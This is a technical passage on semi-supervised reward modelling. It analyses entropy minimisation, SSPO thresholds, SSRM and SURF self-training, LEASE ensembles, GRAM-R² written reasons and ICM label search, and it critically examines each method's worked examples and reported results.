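A reward model trained on few comparisons gives nearly equal scores to the two responses in many unranked pairs. Low-density methods assume that real near-ties are rare, so they adjust the scores until most unranked pairs have a clear winner. Whether this improves the ordering depends on where the pairs came from, and pairs generated by a single policy are the least suitable.

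### Minimising entropy

Grandvalet and Bengio, in *Semi-supervised Learning by Entropy Minimization* (2004), turned the assumption into a penalty that suits any classifier that outputs probabilities. For an unranked pair with margin m, a reward model predicts that the first response wins with probability p = σ(m). The entropy of the prediction measures its uncertainty:

H = −p log p − (1 − p) log(1 − p)

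Entropy is 0.69 at a tie, 0.50 when p is 80%, and close to 0 when the model is nearly certain. The developer multiplies the total entropy of the unranked pairs by λ and adds the result to the Bradley-Terry loss on the comparisons.

The effect on a pair's margin follows from the chain rule. The derivative of H with respect to p is −log(p / (1 − p)), which is −m because the margin is the log-odds of p. The derivative of p with respect to m is p(1 − p). Multiplying the two gives

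dH/dm = −m·p(1 − p)

Gradient descent moves against the gradient, so each step adds a positive multiple of m·p(1 − p) to the margin m. This quantity has the same sign as m, so a positive margin grows, a negative one becomes more negative, and a margin of exactly zero doesn't change.

The push is also weak when the margin is near zero. It is 0.025 at a margin of 0.1, rises to a maximum of 0.224 at a margin of 1.54 (82% confidence), and falls to 0.033 at a margin of 5. A human judgement in favour of the first response gives a push of 1 − p, which is 0.475 at a margin of 0.1.

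Suppose that 10 comparisons and 100 unranked pairs all differ in the same way: one response includes an example and the other does not. Labellers preferred the example in 6 of the 10 comparisons, so the comparisons alone would give it a 60% chance of winning. With λ = 0.1, the best margin satisfies

10 × (0.6 − p) + 0.1 × 100 × m·p(1 − p) = 0

which gives m = 1.54 and p = 82%. The ordering is the same as before, but the model has become much more confident without any new judgement. If 60% of people in general prefer the example, a sample of ten judgements will still favour the plain response about 17% of the time. The penalty would then turn that accident into at least 82% confidence in the wrong ordering.

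### How the ordering can reverse

Minimising entropy can reverse the reward model's ordering of some pairs, because pairs share the model's parameters and widening one pair's margin can change the sign of another's. If the model could set each margin independently, minimising entropy would never reverse an ordering.

Suppose a few comparisons have left the earlier reward model, which has one weight for working and one for length, with w_work = 1 and w_length = −0.2. In the first unranked pair, one response shows one more unit of working and is one unit longer, so its margin is 0.8. In the second, the responses show equal working but one is a unit longer, so the longer response has a margin of −0.2. The table shows two gradient steps of size 1 on the total entropy of these pairs.

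| Steps | w_work | w_length | Margin of first pair | Margin of second pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | −0.20 | 0.80 | −0.20 |
| 1 | 1.17 | −0.08 | 1.09 | −0.08 |
| 2 | 1.38 | +0.11 | 1.48 | +0.11 |

The second pair's entropy pushed w_length down, but the first pair's pushed it up more. The model now ranks the longer response first in the second pair only because length went together with working in the first. If the developer had comparisons between responses that differ only in length, they would counteract this change.

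For a small margin m, entropy is approximately log 2 − m²/8, so reducing it means increasing the sum of the squared margins. One way is to multiply every score by a large number, which doesn't change their order. Grandvalet and Bengio limit this scaling with a separate penalty on the size of the weights. The other way is to turn the weights towards the features that differ most between responses to the same prompt. With the size of the weights fixed, the best direction is essentially the first principal component of those differences. Entropy minimisation therefore shares a weakness with PCA, since the largest differences may have nothing to do with quality.

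### Results on classification tasks

Grandvalet and Bengio first tested entropy minimisation on artificial data, with two bell-shaped clusters in 50 dimensions, between 50 and 200 labelled examples, and up to 100 times as many unlabelled ones. A classifier that ignored the unlabelled examples had an average error rate of 14.9% over 75 settings. Entropy minimisation reduced this to 14.1%, and having every label would have reduced it to 10.4%. The unlabelled examples helped mostly when the classes overlapped little. Earlier theory predicts this, since a learner gains less from an unlabelled example that could easily belong to either class. In preference data, near-ties and disagreement between people correspond to overlapping classes.

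They also tried a case where the correct boundary runs through the middle of both clusters, so the sparse region between them is the wrong place for a boundary. Entropy minimisation did about as well as training on the labels alone, because cross-validation had chosen a λ close to zero. A developer can also choose λ by cross-validation, but this takes comparisons away from training, and a handful of held-out comparisons can't distinguish a helpful λ from a harmful one.

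In a test on 375 photographs of faces, classifiers had to recognise seven expressions with only a tenth of the photographs labelled. Entropy minimisation lowered the error from 53.6% to 52.0%, a difference within the reported uncertainty. A graph method had an error of 63.8%. Grandvalet and Bengio suggest that it linked pictures of the same person rather than pictures with the same expression. A graph of responses can similarly link texts by topic instead of quality.

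### Searching for a sparse boundary

Chapelle and Zien (2005), in *Semi-Supervised Classification by Low Density Separation*, pursue the same idea geometrically, by placing the boundary between classes where there are few data points. A standard tool for this is the transductive support vector machine. For an unranked pair, its penalty would be

max(0, 1 − |m|)

This pushes every margin between −1 and 1 away from zero with a constant strength of 1, which at a margin of 0.1 is about 40 times the push from entropy. Near-ties therefore move quickly further toward whichever side they start on, and the result depends heavily on the reward model's initial errors.

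Classifiers of this kind usually need a rule to stop them from putting every example in one class. A scoring model doesn't, because swapping the two responses turns m into −m, so the two labels always balance. The boundary stays at zero, and training can change only which features decide the side a pair falls on. A pairwise model lacks this symmetry, so it could reach almost zero entropy by always answering "A", whatever the order of the responses. Only the loss on the human comparisons would penalize this.

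Information retrieval has versions of this approach made for ranking. *Transductive learning to rank using association rules* describes a method that extracts preferences between pairs of items from the unlabelled test data and adds them to the loss of a ranking support vector machine. The paper reports better results than the supervised baseline. Clear differences may be more common among search results, which can mix relevant and irrelevant documents, than among a policy's answers to one prompt.

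### Why near-ties are common

When one policy writes both responses independently, the low-density assumption is false for every possible scoring function. Let f(s) be the density of scores among the policy's responses to a prompt. The density of a margin t between two of them is

g(t) = ∫ f(s) f(s + t) ds

and the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives

g(t) ≤ ∫ f(s)² ds = g(0)

A margin of zero is at least as common as any other. This is still true after averaging over prompts, so a developer who trains on such pairs can't create a sparse region around zero by adjusting the scores.

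Not every pair is a near-tie. Suppose that half of a policy's answers are right, half are wrong, and nothing else affects the score much. Then half of the pairs are near-ties, with two right answers or two wrong ones, and the other half have a clear winner. Few pairs fall between the near-ties and the clear wins, so a model with a third category for ties could make use of these sparse regions. *Semi-supervised Learning via Gaussian Processes* (2005) has a similar "null category" between two classes, but it assumes that few data points fall in that category, which is wrong here because half of the pairs are near-ties.

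Pairs from two different policies are more promising. If both policies' scores follow bell curves with a standard deviation of 1 and the developer shuffles the order of the responses, the distribution of score differences dips at zero once the policies' average scores are more than 1.41 apart. At that distance, the stronger policy's response already scores higher in 84% of pairs. The reward model may then widen the margins by learning to recognise the stronger policy's style.

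Entropy minimisation can also make the model overconfident when people disagree. If half of all readers prefer a short answer and half prefer a long one, the correct prediction is 50%, however strongly each reader feels. Suppose that 60% of people prefer response a and entropy minimisation raises the model's prediction from 60% to 95%. The model still ranks the responses correctly, but its average loss on new judgements rises from 0.67 to 1.23. The margin between the two scores also grows from 0.41 to 2.94, so training a policy on them pushes it much harder towards the responses the 60% prefer.

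### When clear preferences speed up learning

Luo and colleagues give a precise version of the idea that people have clear preferences, which they call a margin condition. It compares the best response to each prompt with any rival. For any t between 0 and 1/2, the share of prompts on which the best response's chance of winning exceeds one half by no more than t must be at most

c × t^(α/(1 − α))

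where c is a constant and α lies between 0 and 1. A larger α means that fewer prompts have a close contest at the top. The regret from choosing responses with an estimated reward model is then at most a constant times the squared error in the scores raised to the power 1/(3 − 2α). The next table shows how the bound changes when the squared error is 0.01, ignoring constants.

| α | Limit on prompts within t of a tie | Power | Bound on regret |
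|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | 0.33 | 0.22 |
| 0.5 | Proportional to t | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| 0.8 | Proportional to t⁴ | 0.71 | 0.04 |

Clear preferences help because a small error in the scores can change which response ranks first only if another response scores almost as high. In a simulation, Luo and colleagues replaced the preference probabilities of 10–80% of the comparisons with values between 40% and 60%. As they replaced more probabilities, regret on clean test data increased and varied more between runs.

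The margin condition doesn't justify widening the margins of unranked pairs. It concerns the best response, but a policy may rarely generate it and may generate many pairs of equally mediocre responses. Luo and colleagues' theory and simulation also use only labelled comparisons.

### SSPO: a threshold for single responses

Low-density methods need two responses to each prompt. Semi-supervised preference optimisation (SSPO), which Lee and colleagues presented at the ICLR 2026 conference, needs only one, because it compares each response's score with a threshold.

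SSPO trains a policy directly, and the policy's own probabilities supply the score:

r(x, y) = (β / |y|) log π(y | x)

where |y| is the number of tokens in the response and β is 10. This implicit reward comes from SimPO, an earlier method for training a policy on comparisons without a separate reward model. For each comparison, SSPO uses SimPO's loss, which is the Bradley-Terry loss with 2 subtracted from the margin, so that the chosen response has to lead by a clear amount.

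The threshold δ comes from the comparisons. Lee and colleagues choose the value that minimises

P(win) × (share of winners below δ) + P(loss) × (share of losers above δ)

and set both probabilities to 0.5 for the unlabelled responses. Setting the derivative to zero then puts the threshold at a point where the density curves of the winners' and losers' scores cross. To estimate each curve, they place a small bell curve on every score in the current batch and average them, a technique called kernel density estimation. They search 200 candidate thresholds and keep a running average that gives each new batch a weight of 5%. They also standardise the scores with a running mean and standard deviation, since the scores shift as the policy trains.

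SSPO then treats each single response as if it had competed against an imaginary response with a score of δ. The loss is −log σ(r − δ) for a response above the threshold and −log σ(δ − r) for one below it, so training pushes scores away from the threshold on both sides. The push is strongest for responses near the threshold, whose labels are the least certain. For responses above the threshold, its strength is σ(δ − r), which is 0.5 at the threshold and only 0.12 for a response 2 points above it. Lee and colleagues write that responses far above the threshold receive a strong push, but their formula gives them a weak one.

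A label on a single response can change the ordering of responses here because a policy's probabilities for all responses to a prompt must sum to 1. Raising the probability of one response lowers the total probability of the others, so that response tends to move up the ordering.

Early in training, the pseudo-labels are unreliable, so SSPO starts with all the weight on the comparisons and reduces it over time. At step τ, the weight on the comparisons is

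max(n_L / (n_L + n_U), e^(−kτ))

where n_L is the number of comparisons, n_U is the number of single responses and k is the decay rate. The single responses get the rest. With 611 comparisons and 20,786 single responses, the minimum weight is 0.029. For Mistral-7B, however, Lee and colleagues set k to 0.001 and went through the data twice in batches of 64, or about 670 steps. If each batch counts as a step, the weight on the comparisons only fell to about 0.51. This may be why the schedule made little difference: a fixed weight of 0.5 gave a length-corrected win rate of 26.0%, compared with 26.7% with the schedule.

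### What the theorem requires

Lee and colleagues support the threshold with a theorem, which states conditions under which a single value separates every winner in the comparisons from every loser. Let the average scores of winners and losers be μ_w and μ_l, and suppose that extreme scores are at least as rare as they would be under bell curves with standard deviations σ_w and σ_l. If the threshold lies t₁ above μ_l and t₂ below μ_w, it separates the two groups with probability at least 1 − α whenever

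n_L × (e^(−t₁²/2σ_l²) + e^(−t₂²/2σ_w²)) ≤ α

(This α is an error probability and has nothing to do with the one in the margin condition.) With 611 comparisons, 95% confidence and both standard deviations equal to 1, the smallest gap between the averages has t₁ = t₂ = t, so

1,222 × e^(−t²/2) = 0.05, which gives t = √(2 ln 24,440) = 4.5

The averages must therefore be about nine standard deviations apart. The bound is slightly loose, but even with exact bell curves, the same argument gives a required gap of about 7.9 standard deviations.

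Real preferences are much less clear than this. If winners' and losers' scores are independent bell curves, a gap of only 0.95 standard deviations between their averages is enough to order 75% of pairs correctly. A threshold halfway between the averages would then mislabel 32% of responses. More comparisons make the theorem's condition harder to meet, because every additional score has to fall on the correct side of the threshold. With all 61,135 comparisons in UltraFeedback, the required gap is almost 11 standard deviations.

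Lee and colleagues call the theorem a conceptual foundation. SSPO can work without perfect separation if the pseudo-labels are right often enough, but the theorem gives no reason to expect that they will be on real data.

### One threshold for every prompt

A single threshold also requires scores to mean the same thing on different prompts. Comparisons can't ensure this, because raising or lowering all the scores for one prompt by the same amount doesn't change the margin.

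SSPO's score depends heavily on the prompt. A request to recite the alphabet has a predictable answer, so even a poor response may have a high average probability per token, while a good poem may have a low one. Suppose the better and worse responses score −2 and −4 on one prompt and −6 and −8 on another. The policy orders both pairs correctly, with a margin of 2 in each. But a threshold of −5 labels both responses to the first prompt as winners and both to the second as losers, so half the labels are wrong.

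In the bell-curve example, adding differences between prompts' average scores, with a standard deviation of 2, would leave the accuracy on pairs at 75% but raise the share of mislabelled responses from 32% to 42%. Standardising all the scores together, as SSPO does, doesn't remove these differences. A developer could generate several responses to each prompt and subtract their average score from each, but that would give up SSPO's main advantage of needing only one response per prompt.

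### How much of SSPO's gain comes from learning preferences

Lee and colleagues evaluated the trained policies on AlpacaEval 2.0, with GPT-4-Turbo as the judge. The next table gives length-corrected win rates for policies trained with 1% of the UltraFeedback comparisons. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) and SimPO train only on these comparisons. SPA also has the policy write and label new responses. He and colleagues' SSRM adds a reward model's confident rankings.

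| Method | Mistral-7B | Llama3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| SSPO | 26.7% | 14.8% |
| SPA | 18.2% | 13.4% |
| DPO | 17.0% | 12.1% |
| SSRM | 14.9% | 14.9% |
| SimPO | 13.2% | 14.3% |

SSPO leads by a wide margin on Mistral-7B, but on Llama3-8B it is level with SSRM and barely ahead of SimPO. With 10% of the comparisons, it leads on both models, with 30.0% on Mistral-7B and 20.7% on Llama3-8B. It doesn't always win in specialised domains. In a medical experiment with a Mistral-based model and 1% of the labels, DPO had the highest length-corrected win rate, at 8.7%.

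The baselines on Mistral-7B were also trained much less. DPO went through 611 comparisons once in batches of 64, or about ten updates, so the policy can hardly have changed. SSPO made about 670 updates at 20 times the learning rate. Lee and colleagues searched for the best learning rate for each method, but that can't make up for so little data.

Some controls imitate all the single responses instead of sorting them by the threshold. These are a fairer test because they train on the same text as SSPO. SimPO plus imitation is the closest match, since SSPO uses SimPO's loss and score.

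| Mistral-7B, length-corrected win rate | 1% of comparisons | 10% of comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| SimPO | 13.2% | 18.1% |
| SimPO plus imitation | 25.1% | 27.3% |
| SSPO | 26.7% | 30.0% |
| DPO plus imitation | 26.5% | 29.5% |

Imitation accounts for 11.9 of the 13.5 points that SSPO gains over SimPO with 1% of the comparisons, and for 9.2 of the 11.9 points with 10%. Sorting the responses therefore added at most 1.6 and 2.7 points. AlpacaEval has 805 prompts, so sampling alone gives each win rate a standard error of about 1.5 points. Lee and colleagues fixed the weight on imitation at 1, and tuning it might have narrowed the gap further. They argue that the remaining advantage comes from preferences hidden in the single responses, but the advantage is too small to establish this.

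The SSPO case studies are also consistent with imitation. When asked how to sew on a button, the SSPO policy gave numbered steps and a list of materials, much like a response to a similar question in the unlabelled data. A policy can learn that format by copying good answers, without getting better at distinguishing them from bad ones.

The only direct test of the ordering used artificial preferences. Each prompt was a list of ten random words, and the shortest word was always better than the longest. With 10 comparisons and 1,000 single responses, SSPO ordered 84.1% of test pairs correctly, compared with 76.2% for the best baseline. With 100 comparisons, the figures were 96.0% and 84.6%. The task suits a threshold unusually well because word length decides every comparison and the shortest and longest words are never nearly tied.

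Even this result needs caution. When Lee and colleagues swapped the winner and loser in half of the 10 comparisons, which should leave almost no information about which word is better, SSPO still scored 75.7%. With 100 comparisons, half of them swapped, it scored 56.3%. The high score with 10 comparisons may be luck, or it may arise because GPT-2, the underlying language model, tends to give short words a higher probability. If GPT-2's tendency is the cause, amplifying it could also explain some of SSPO's advantage in the clean test.

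## Training on the model's own confident rankings

SSPO labels single responses with scores from the policy it is training. In self-training, the reward model similarly ranks pairs that people haven't ranked, then trains on its own rankings. This adds no new human judgements, so it helps only if most of the rankings are right and training on them improves how the model orders other pairs.

### How SSRM works

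He and colleagues applied self-training to language-model reward models in 2024 and called the method semi-supervised reward modelling (SSRM). They first train a pairwise model on the human comparisons. Each later round has three steps:

1. The model reads every unranked pair and picks A or B.
2. He and colleagues keep the pairs on which the model gives its pick a probability of at least 0.8, which means a margin of at least 1.386.
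3. They train a new model on the human comparisons and the pairs they kept.

The new model starts from the original language model and goes through the data once, because several passes tend to cause overfitting. It then relabels all the unranked pairs, so a pair's label can change from one round to the next.

The method relies on rounding the model's probabilities up to certainties. Suppose the model gives response A an 80% chance of winning. If the developer stores that probability, q, as the label, the gradient of the loss with respect to the margin m is σ(m) − q. This is zero when σ(m) = q, so a new model trained on such labels can at best copy the old one. If the developer instead rounds the label up to "A wins", the gradient is σ(m) − 1, and training keeps widening the margin. The effect is close to minimising entropy, and *SURF* (Park, Seo and colleagues, 2022) describes pseudo-labelling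 as a form of entropy minimisation.

Rounding does the most damage on near-ties, where the label is little better than chance, and the threshold removes these pairs. However, the model already orders the remaining pairs confidently, so it has little left to learn about them directly. The benefit has to come from other features the winning responses share. Suppose a model scores answers higher for showing more working, and the answers with more working also state their units. Training on the confident pairs then teaches it to score answers higher for stating units, so it can order two answers that differ only in whether they state units. The same process can also teach it to score longer answers higher, as in the earlier example of entropy minimisation.

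### How much SSRM gained

He et al. kept the labels on one-sixteenth of their data for Llama3-8B and on a quarter for Gemma-2B. The table gives average accuracy on RewardBench.

| Stage | Llama3-8B | Gemma-2B |
|---|---|---|
| Before reward training | 51.99% | 48.34% |
| Labelled part only | 68.83% | 52.44% |
| After round 1 | 78.98% | 55.34% |
| After round 2 | 82.78% | 62.24% |
| After round 3 | 84.19% | 62.54% |
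| All labels | 86.21% | 65.76% |

Self-training closed 88% of the gap between training on some of the labels and training on all of them for Llama, and 76% for Gemma. Llama also scored 83.72% when trained on a quarter of the labels without self-training. By this measure, three rounds of self-training improved Llama about as much as quadrupling the number of human labels.

The models also grew more confident. About 51,000 of Llama's 656,000 unranked pairs passed the threshold in the first round, and about 308,000 did in the third. Greater confidence is a bad sign if accuracy doesn't keep up with it. Gemma had been underconfident after the labelled stage, and He and colleagues found that its probabilities matched its accuracy better after three rounds.

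The better reward model also produced a better policy. He and colleagues had two versions of Gemma label the same pairs and used each set of labels to train a policy with DPO. On MT-Bench, where GPT-4 grades responses out of 10, the policy scored 1.41 before DPO, 1.76 with labels from the partly trained version and 2.29 with labels from the self-trained one, all of which are low scores.

By most developers' standards, these experiments had plenty of labels. One-sixteenth of the data is 43,750 comparisons and a quarter is 175,000. At the $10–30 per expert comparison that Lee et al. report, even the smaller set would cost between $440,000 and $1.3 million. He et al. warn that a model trained on scarce labels may be too inaccurate to label more data, and when Lee et al. later ran SSRM with 611 comparisons, the resulting policy did worse than plain DPO on Mistral-7B. In the original experiments,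 the unranked pairs also came from the same datasets as the comparisons, so they covered the same topics.

Part of the gain could also have come from seeing more text in the right format, whatever the labels were. In its third round, Llama trained on eight times as many examples as in the labelled stage. Training on the same pairs with random pseudo-labels, or for longer on the human comparisons, would help to separate the effect of extra training from that of the pseudo-labels.

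### Confirmation bias

A model that trains on its own labels can become more certain of its mistakes, which is known as confirmation bias. Suppose that a reward model has length as its only feature, and that the longer response won 8 of 10 human comparisons. As in the earlier length example, the best fit gives the longer response an 80% chance of winning. The model now labels 1,000 unranked pairs with the same difference in length. It picks the longer response every time, and every pair just meets the 0.8 threshold. After retraining on all 1,010 pairs, its estimate is

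(8 + 1,000) / (10 + 1,000) = 99.8%

and the margin has grown from 1.386 to ln(1,008 / 2) = 6.22.

If people choose the longer response 80% of the time, the model's ranking is still right and its only error is overconfidence, which can also result from entropy minimisation. If people are evenly divided, ten judgements will split 8–2 or more unevenly about 11% of the time, and self-training would then make the model nearly certain of a preference that arose by chance.

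The mistake also becomes harder to correct. Before self-training, seven more judgements in favour of the shorter response would have reversed the ordering, by 9 to 8. With the pseudo-labels still in the training set, reversing it would take 1,007. A developer who collects new comparisons should therefore retrain the reward model on the human comparisons alone, then generate the pseudo-labels again.

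A confidence threshold does little against errors caused by the reward model's biases. It removes pairs ranked with low confidence, but a model with a length bias gives its most confident rankings when one response is much longer than the other.

RewardBench's two chat categories offer a rough test for bias towards longer responses, because the better response tends to be longer in Chat and simpler in Chat Hard. Gemma scored 50.00% on Chat Hard before any reward training, 35.96% after training on the labelled quarter, and 35.65% after three rounds of self-training. Training on all the labels gave only 37.50%, so the human comparisons seem to have introduced the bias, and self-training preserved it.

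He and colleagues also tested PairRM, a model with 0.4 billion parameters that was already trained to predict preferences. They gave it no labels, so any change came from its own rankings. Its average score rose from 58.03% to 70.12%, but its Chat Hard score fell from 53.29% to 42.98%, far more than sampling error would explain. Nearly all of the improvement was in safety, where accuracy rose from 39.80% to 88.91%. He and colleagues suggest that PairRM's original training lacked safety data and that the unlabelled pairs filled the gap. This doesn't explain how a model that got most safety pairs wrong could have labelled new ones correctly.

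Llama showed the opposite pattern. Training on the labelled part lowered its Chat Hard score from 53.29% to 40.79%, which means it ordered most of these pairs wrongly. Self-training then raised the score to 59.21% without any new human labels.

### When self-training corrects mistakes

*Theoretical Analysis of Self-Training with Deep Networks on Unlabeled Data* (Wei, Shen and colleagues, 2020) gives conditions under which a model can be more accurate than the pseudo-labels it learned from. The theory covers classification in general. For preferences, each example is a pair of responses, and the two classes are "first response better" and "second response better".

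Two examples count as neighbours if small changes to each, such as rewording, can produce the same text. The main condition, called expansion, says that any small set of examples in a class has a noticeably larger set of neighbours in that class. If P is the distribution of examples within the class, then for every set V with P(V) ≤ a,

P(neighbours of V) ≥ min(c × P(V), 1)

where c is greater than 1 and the neighbours include V itself. A second condition, separation, says that neighbours rarely have different correct labels. The model must also do more than fit the pseudo-labels: training penalises it for giving neighbours different answers.

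Suppose the pseudo-labels are wrong for 10% of a class and c is 3. The wrongly labelled examples and their neighbours then make up at least 30% of the class, so at least 20% of the class is correctly labelled neighbours. The model cannot fit the labels of both groups while giving neighbours the same prediction. It contradicts fewer labels by going against the wrong 10% than the correct 20%, so it learns the right answer for the wrongly labelled examples.

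Training on the model's own rankings only works if its mistakes are scattered among correct labels. Suppose a reward model has learned from chat prompts to prefer long answers and gets every coding pair wrong. The neighbours of a coding pair are other coding pairs with the same mistake, so no correct labels are nearby. Separation, the assumption that neighbouring pairs have the same correct label, can also fail. When one digit decides which of two answers is right, a rewording that changes the digit would make neighbours of pairs with opposite correct labels.

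The theory by Wei and colleagues requires far less unlabelled data than the theorem by Singh and colleagues, whose requirement grew exponentially with the number of dimensions. Wei and colleagues assume expansion in the whole population of examples instead of in the sample, and they rely on the neural network to generalise between the examples it sees. The number of unlabelled examples needed then depends polynomially on how widely the network separates the classes and how sharply its output can change. Their evidence that expansion holds in practice comes from images produced by a generative model, so it is weak evidence that expansion holds for pairs of responses.

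Self-training also needs a good enough starting point. *Self-Training* (2022), a survey, describes a result for linear classifiers trained first on a few labelled examples and then on their own predicted labels. These classifiers reach the correct answer with fewer labels than supervised training needs, but only under assumptions about the starting point and the amount of unlabelled data.

The theory does not strictly apply to SSRM, which doesn't penalise the model for giving different answers on neighbouring examples, apart from shuffling the order of the responses. A large network that generalises smoothly could have a similar effect to such a penalty. That might explain why Llama recovered on Chat Hard and Gemma did not, although He and colleagues attribute Gemma's trouble to its limited capacity to learn both chat categories at once.

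### SURF: the same label for altered copies

SURF, a method for simulated robots, comes closer to what the theory requires. Park and colleagues label a pair of recordings of a robot's behaviour that no human has compared if the reward model is more than 99% confident in its ranking, or 99.9% on some tasks. They then cut both recordings to the same random length, at random starting points, and train the model to give the shortened pair the label it gave the full one. They shorten the human-labelled pairs too. This assumes that someone who prefers one recording to another would usually still prefer it if both started a little later.

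Cropping lets the model learn more from its confident labels. On the original pair, a label at 99% confidence produces a gradient of only 0.01. If the model is only 70% confident about the shortened pair, the same label produces a gradient of 0.3. SSRM instead gets larger gradients by restarting from a model that has not yet learned the labels.

On a window-opening task, SURF needed 400 comparisons to match a robot trained on the true reward, while PEBBLE, the standard method it builds on, needed about 2,500. On a walking task with 100 comparisons, pseudo-labels and cropping each improved on PEBBLE, and the two together worked best. The advantage over PEBBLE was largest with only 50 or 100 comparisons. A confidence threshold of 95% did worse than 97% or higher. Park and colleagues suggest that the best threshold may be higher than the 95% common in image classification because there are only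 two possible labels.

Two features of the set-up favour SURF. A program that knew the true reward made all the comparisons, so there were no disagreements or slips. The true score of a clip is also the sum of the rewards at each step, and cropping both clips usually leaves the larger sum larger. This doesn't carry over to text, where cutting the last line from a proof may remove its only mistake and make the label wrong. Paraphrasing both responses would be safer, provided that the paraphrase keeps every fact and people don't care about the wording. The type of alteration matters even for robots. PEBBLE's results got worse when Park and colleagues trained it on clips with added random noise.

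### LEASE: asking several models

*LEASE* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2024) starts from 100 comparisons and filters pseudo-labels with three reward models instead of one. It keeps a pair if the models' average confidence is above 85% or 95%, depending on the task, and the standard deviation of their probabilities is below 0.05 or 0.08. The pairs come from a learned simulator that predicts what the robot would do, so generating them doesn't require running the robot.

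On three tasks with a simulated hand, the table compares the average accuracy of the pseudo-labels under different filters.

| Filter | Pseudo-label accuracy |
|---|---|
| Confidence and agreement | 87.4% |
| Confidence only | 86.0% |
| Agreement only | 85.1% |
| None | 85.4% |

The combined filter gained two points. The paper's text reports improvements of 2.8% to 6.9% on the individual tasks, but its table does not support these figures. Filtering still mattered for the reward model, because on two locomotion tasks a model trained on unfiltered pseudo-labels predicted the true reward less accurately than one trained on the 100 comparisons alone.

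Liu and colleagues also prove a bound on the reward model's expected loss that shows why more unlabelled pairs may not help. Two of its terms are

η × Ω and 3 × √(ln(2/δ) / (2(n_L + n_U)))

where η is the share of wrong pseudo-labels, Ω is the largest possible loss on a pair, n_L and n_U are the numbers of labelled and unlabelled pairs, and the bound holds with probability at least 1 − δ. For 95% confidence and 100 comparisons, adding 10,000 unlabelled pairs lowers the second term from 0.41 to 0.04. But with 12.6% of pseudo-labels wrong, as in the best row of the table, and a largest loss of 4.6 (a predicted probability of 1%), the first term is 0.58. Adding more pairs never reduces it. The bound is a worst case, so it doesn't prove that the pseudo-labels do more harm than good, but it shows that their accuracy can matter more than their number.

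The effect on the final policies was uneven. Liu and colleagues used two standard algorithms to train policies on six locomotion datasets, with preferences from crowd workers. With one algorithm, the average score rose from 59.4 with 100 comparisons to 64.4 with LEASE, close to the 64.5 reached with 2,000 comparisons. With the other, it rose from 65.2 to 66.4, far below the 77.9 reached with 2,000. They attribute the weakest results to the narrow range of behaviour in some datasets, so the simulator produced little variety.

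An ensemble only catches mistakes that its members don't all make. Three reward models trained on the same 10 comparisons from the length example would all learn to score longer responses higher, so they would agree on every pair.

### GRAM-R²: adding written reasons

In *GRAM-R²*, Wang, Mu and colleagues (2026) have the reward model write out its reasoning before it picks a response. Park and colleagues used pseudo-labels to train reward models for robots in 2022, and SSRM also came before *GRAM-R²*, though Wang, Mu and colleagues say that, to their knowledge, their paper is the first to apply self-training to reward models.

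Human explanations are even scarcer than human comparisons, so Wang, Mu and colleagues first train a separate 14-billion-parameter model to write them, using 40,500 examples with human feedback. Given a prompt, two responses and the winner, this model writes a justification for the choice. They then use it to add explanations to about a million labelled comparisons and train the reward model on the result.

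The reward model then goes through three rounds of self-training. In each round, it labels 750,000 unranked pairs from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer websites, by majority vote over several attempts. The explaining model writes a reason for each of the 500,000 most confident labels, and the reward model trains again. Keeping 300,000 or 700,000 pairs gave worse results than keeping 500,000, presumably because the smaller set had too little new material and the larger one had too many wrong labels.

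On RM-Bench, a benchmark that tests whether a reward model can notice subtle errors and ignore style, the 8B versions scored as follows.

| Training | RM-Bench accuracy |
|---|---|
| Labelled comparisons, no written reasons | 79.2% |
| Labelled comparisons and self-training, no written reasons | 80.4% |
| Self-training with reasons, without the million labelled comparisons | 82.6% |
| Full method, with the reward model writing its own reasons | 84.1% |
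| Full method | 85.7% |

Plain self-training on 1.5 million pairs added about 1.2 points here, much less than in SSRM, because the reward model had already learned from a million human-labelled comparisons and had less to gain. Written reasons added another 5.3 points. These results are stronger evidence about reasoning than about unlabelled data, and some of the benefit must come from the human explanations, which the baseline in the first row did not have.

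The third row is more relevant to a developer with few comparisons. In that row, the method used none of the million labelled comparisons and still beat a model trained on all of them. But it needed the 40,500 examples with human feedback and a strong language model to explain them.

The reasons also bring a risk of their own. The explaining model always argues for the label it receives, so if the pseudo-label is wrong, it writes a case for the worse response. Wang, Mu and colleagues sample four explanations for each pair and keep the one with the highest value of

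−log π(reason | pair, label) / log π(reason)

where π is the explaining model's probability. Suppose that a specific explanation has a log-probability of −50 given the pair and −100 on its own, and a generic one has −40 and −45. They score −0.50 and −0.89, so the specific one wins. The formula therefore favours explanations that fit the pair closely, but it does not check whether they are true. A detailed argument for the wrong answer can score just as well as one for the right answer.

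### Choosing all the labels together

The methods so far label each pair separately and hope that the confident labels are right. Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, instead look for a set of labels that make sense together. Their method, Internal Coherence Maximization (ICM), uses no human labels at all. It gives a pretrained language model a short description of the task, such as judging whether response A is more helpful and harmless than response B, and searches for the labels that maximise

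U = α × Σ log P(y_i | x_i, all the other labelled examples) − number of contradictions

Here x_i is a pair, y_i is its label, and α sets the balance between the two parts. The first part is high when the model can predict each label from the others, which suggests that the labels all follow one idea. The second part penalises contradictions, such as labelling A better than B and also B better than A. Without this penalty, giving every example the same label would score well.

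Trying every combination of labels would take far too long, so the search works step by step. It starts with about eight random labels. At each step, it picks an example, gives it the label the model rates most likely given the others, and repairs any contradictions. It keeps the change if U rises. If U falls by d, it keeps the change with probability e^(−d/T), where T shrinks as the search goes on. With d = 2, for example, the chance is 14% when T is 1 and 2% when T is 0.5. The search can also change earlier labels, so it can correct early mistakes that ordinary self-training might build on.

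The starting point still matters. When Wen and colleagues began with labels for every example, whether random or the model's own first guesses, the search often got stuck with poor labels. This is confirmation bias again, because wrong labels reinforce one another once there are enough of them.

In tests with Llama 3 models, ICM matched training on correct labels for judging mathematical solutions and the truth of common claims. On preference pairs from the Alpaca dataset, it did better than training on labels from human annotators. Each training pair had one annotator's label, whereas each test label was a majority vote of four people, so individual disagreements and mistakes put the human-trained model at a disadvantage. Wen and colleagues found the results suspiciously good, so they removed the labels from the data files and reran the search, and one of them reproduced the findings with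 separate code and a different model. These checks rule out labels leaking into the search, but the models' pre-training data could still have included some of these public datasets.

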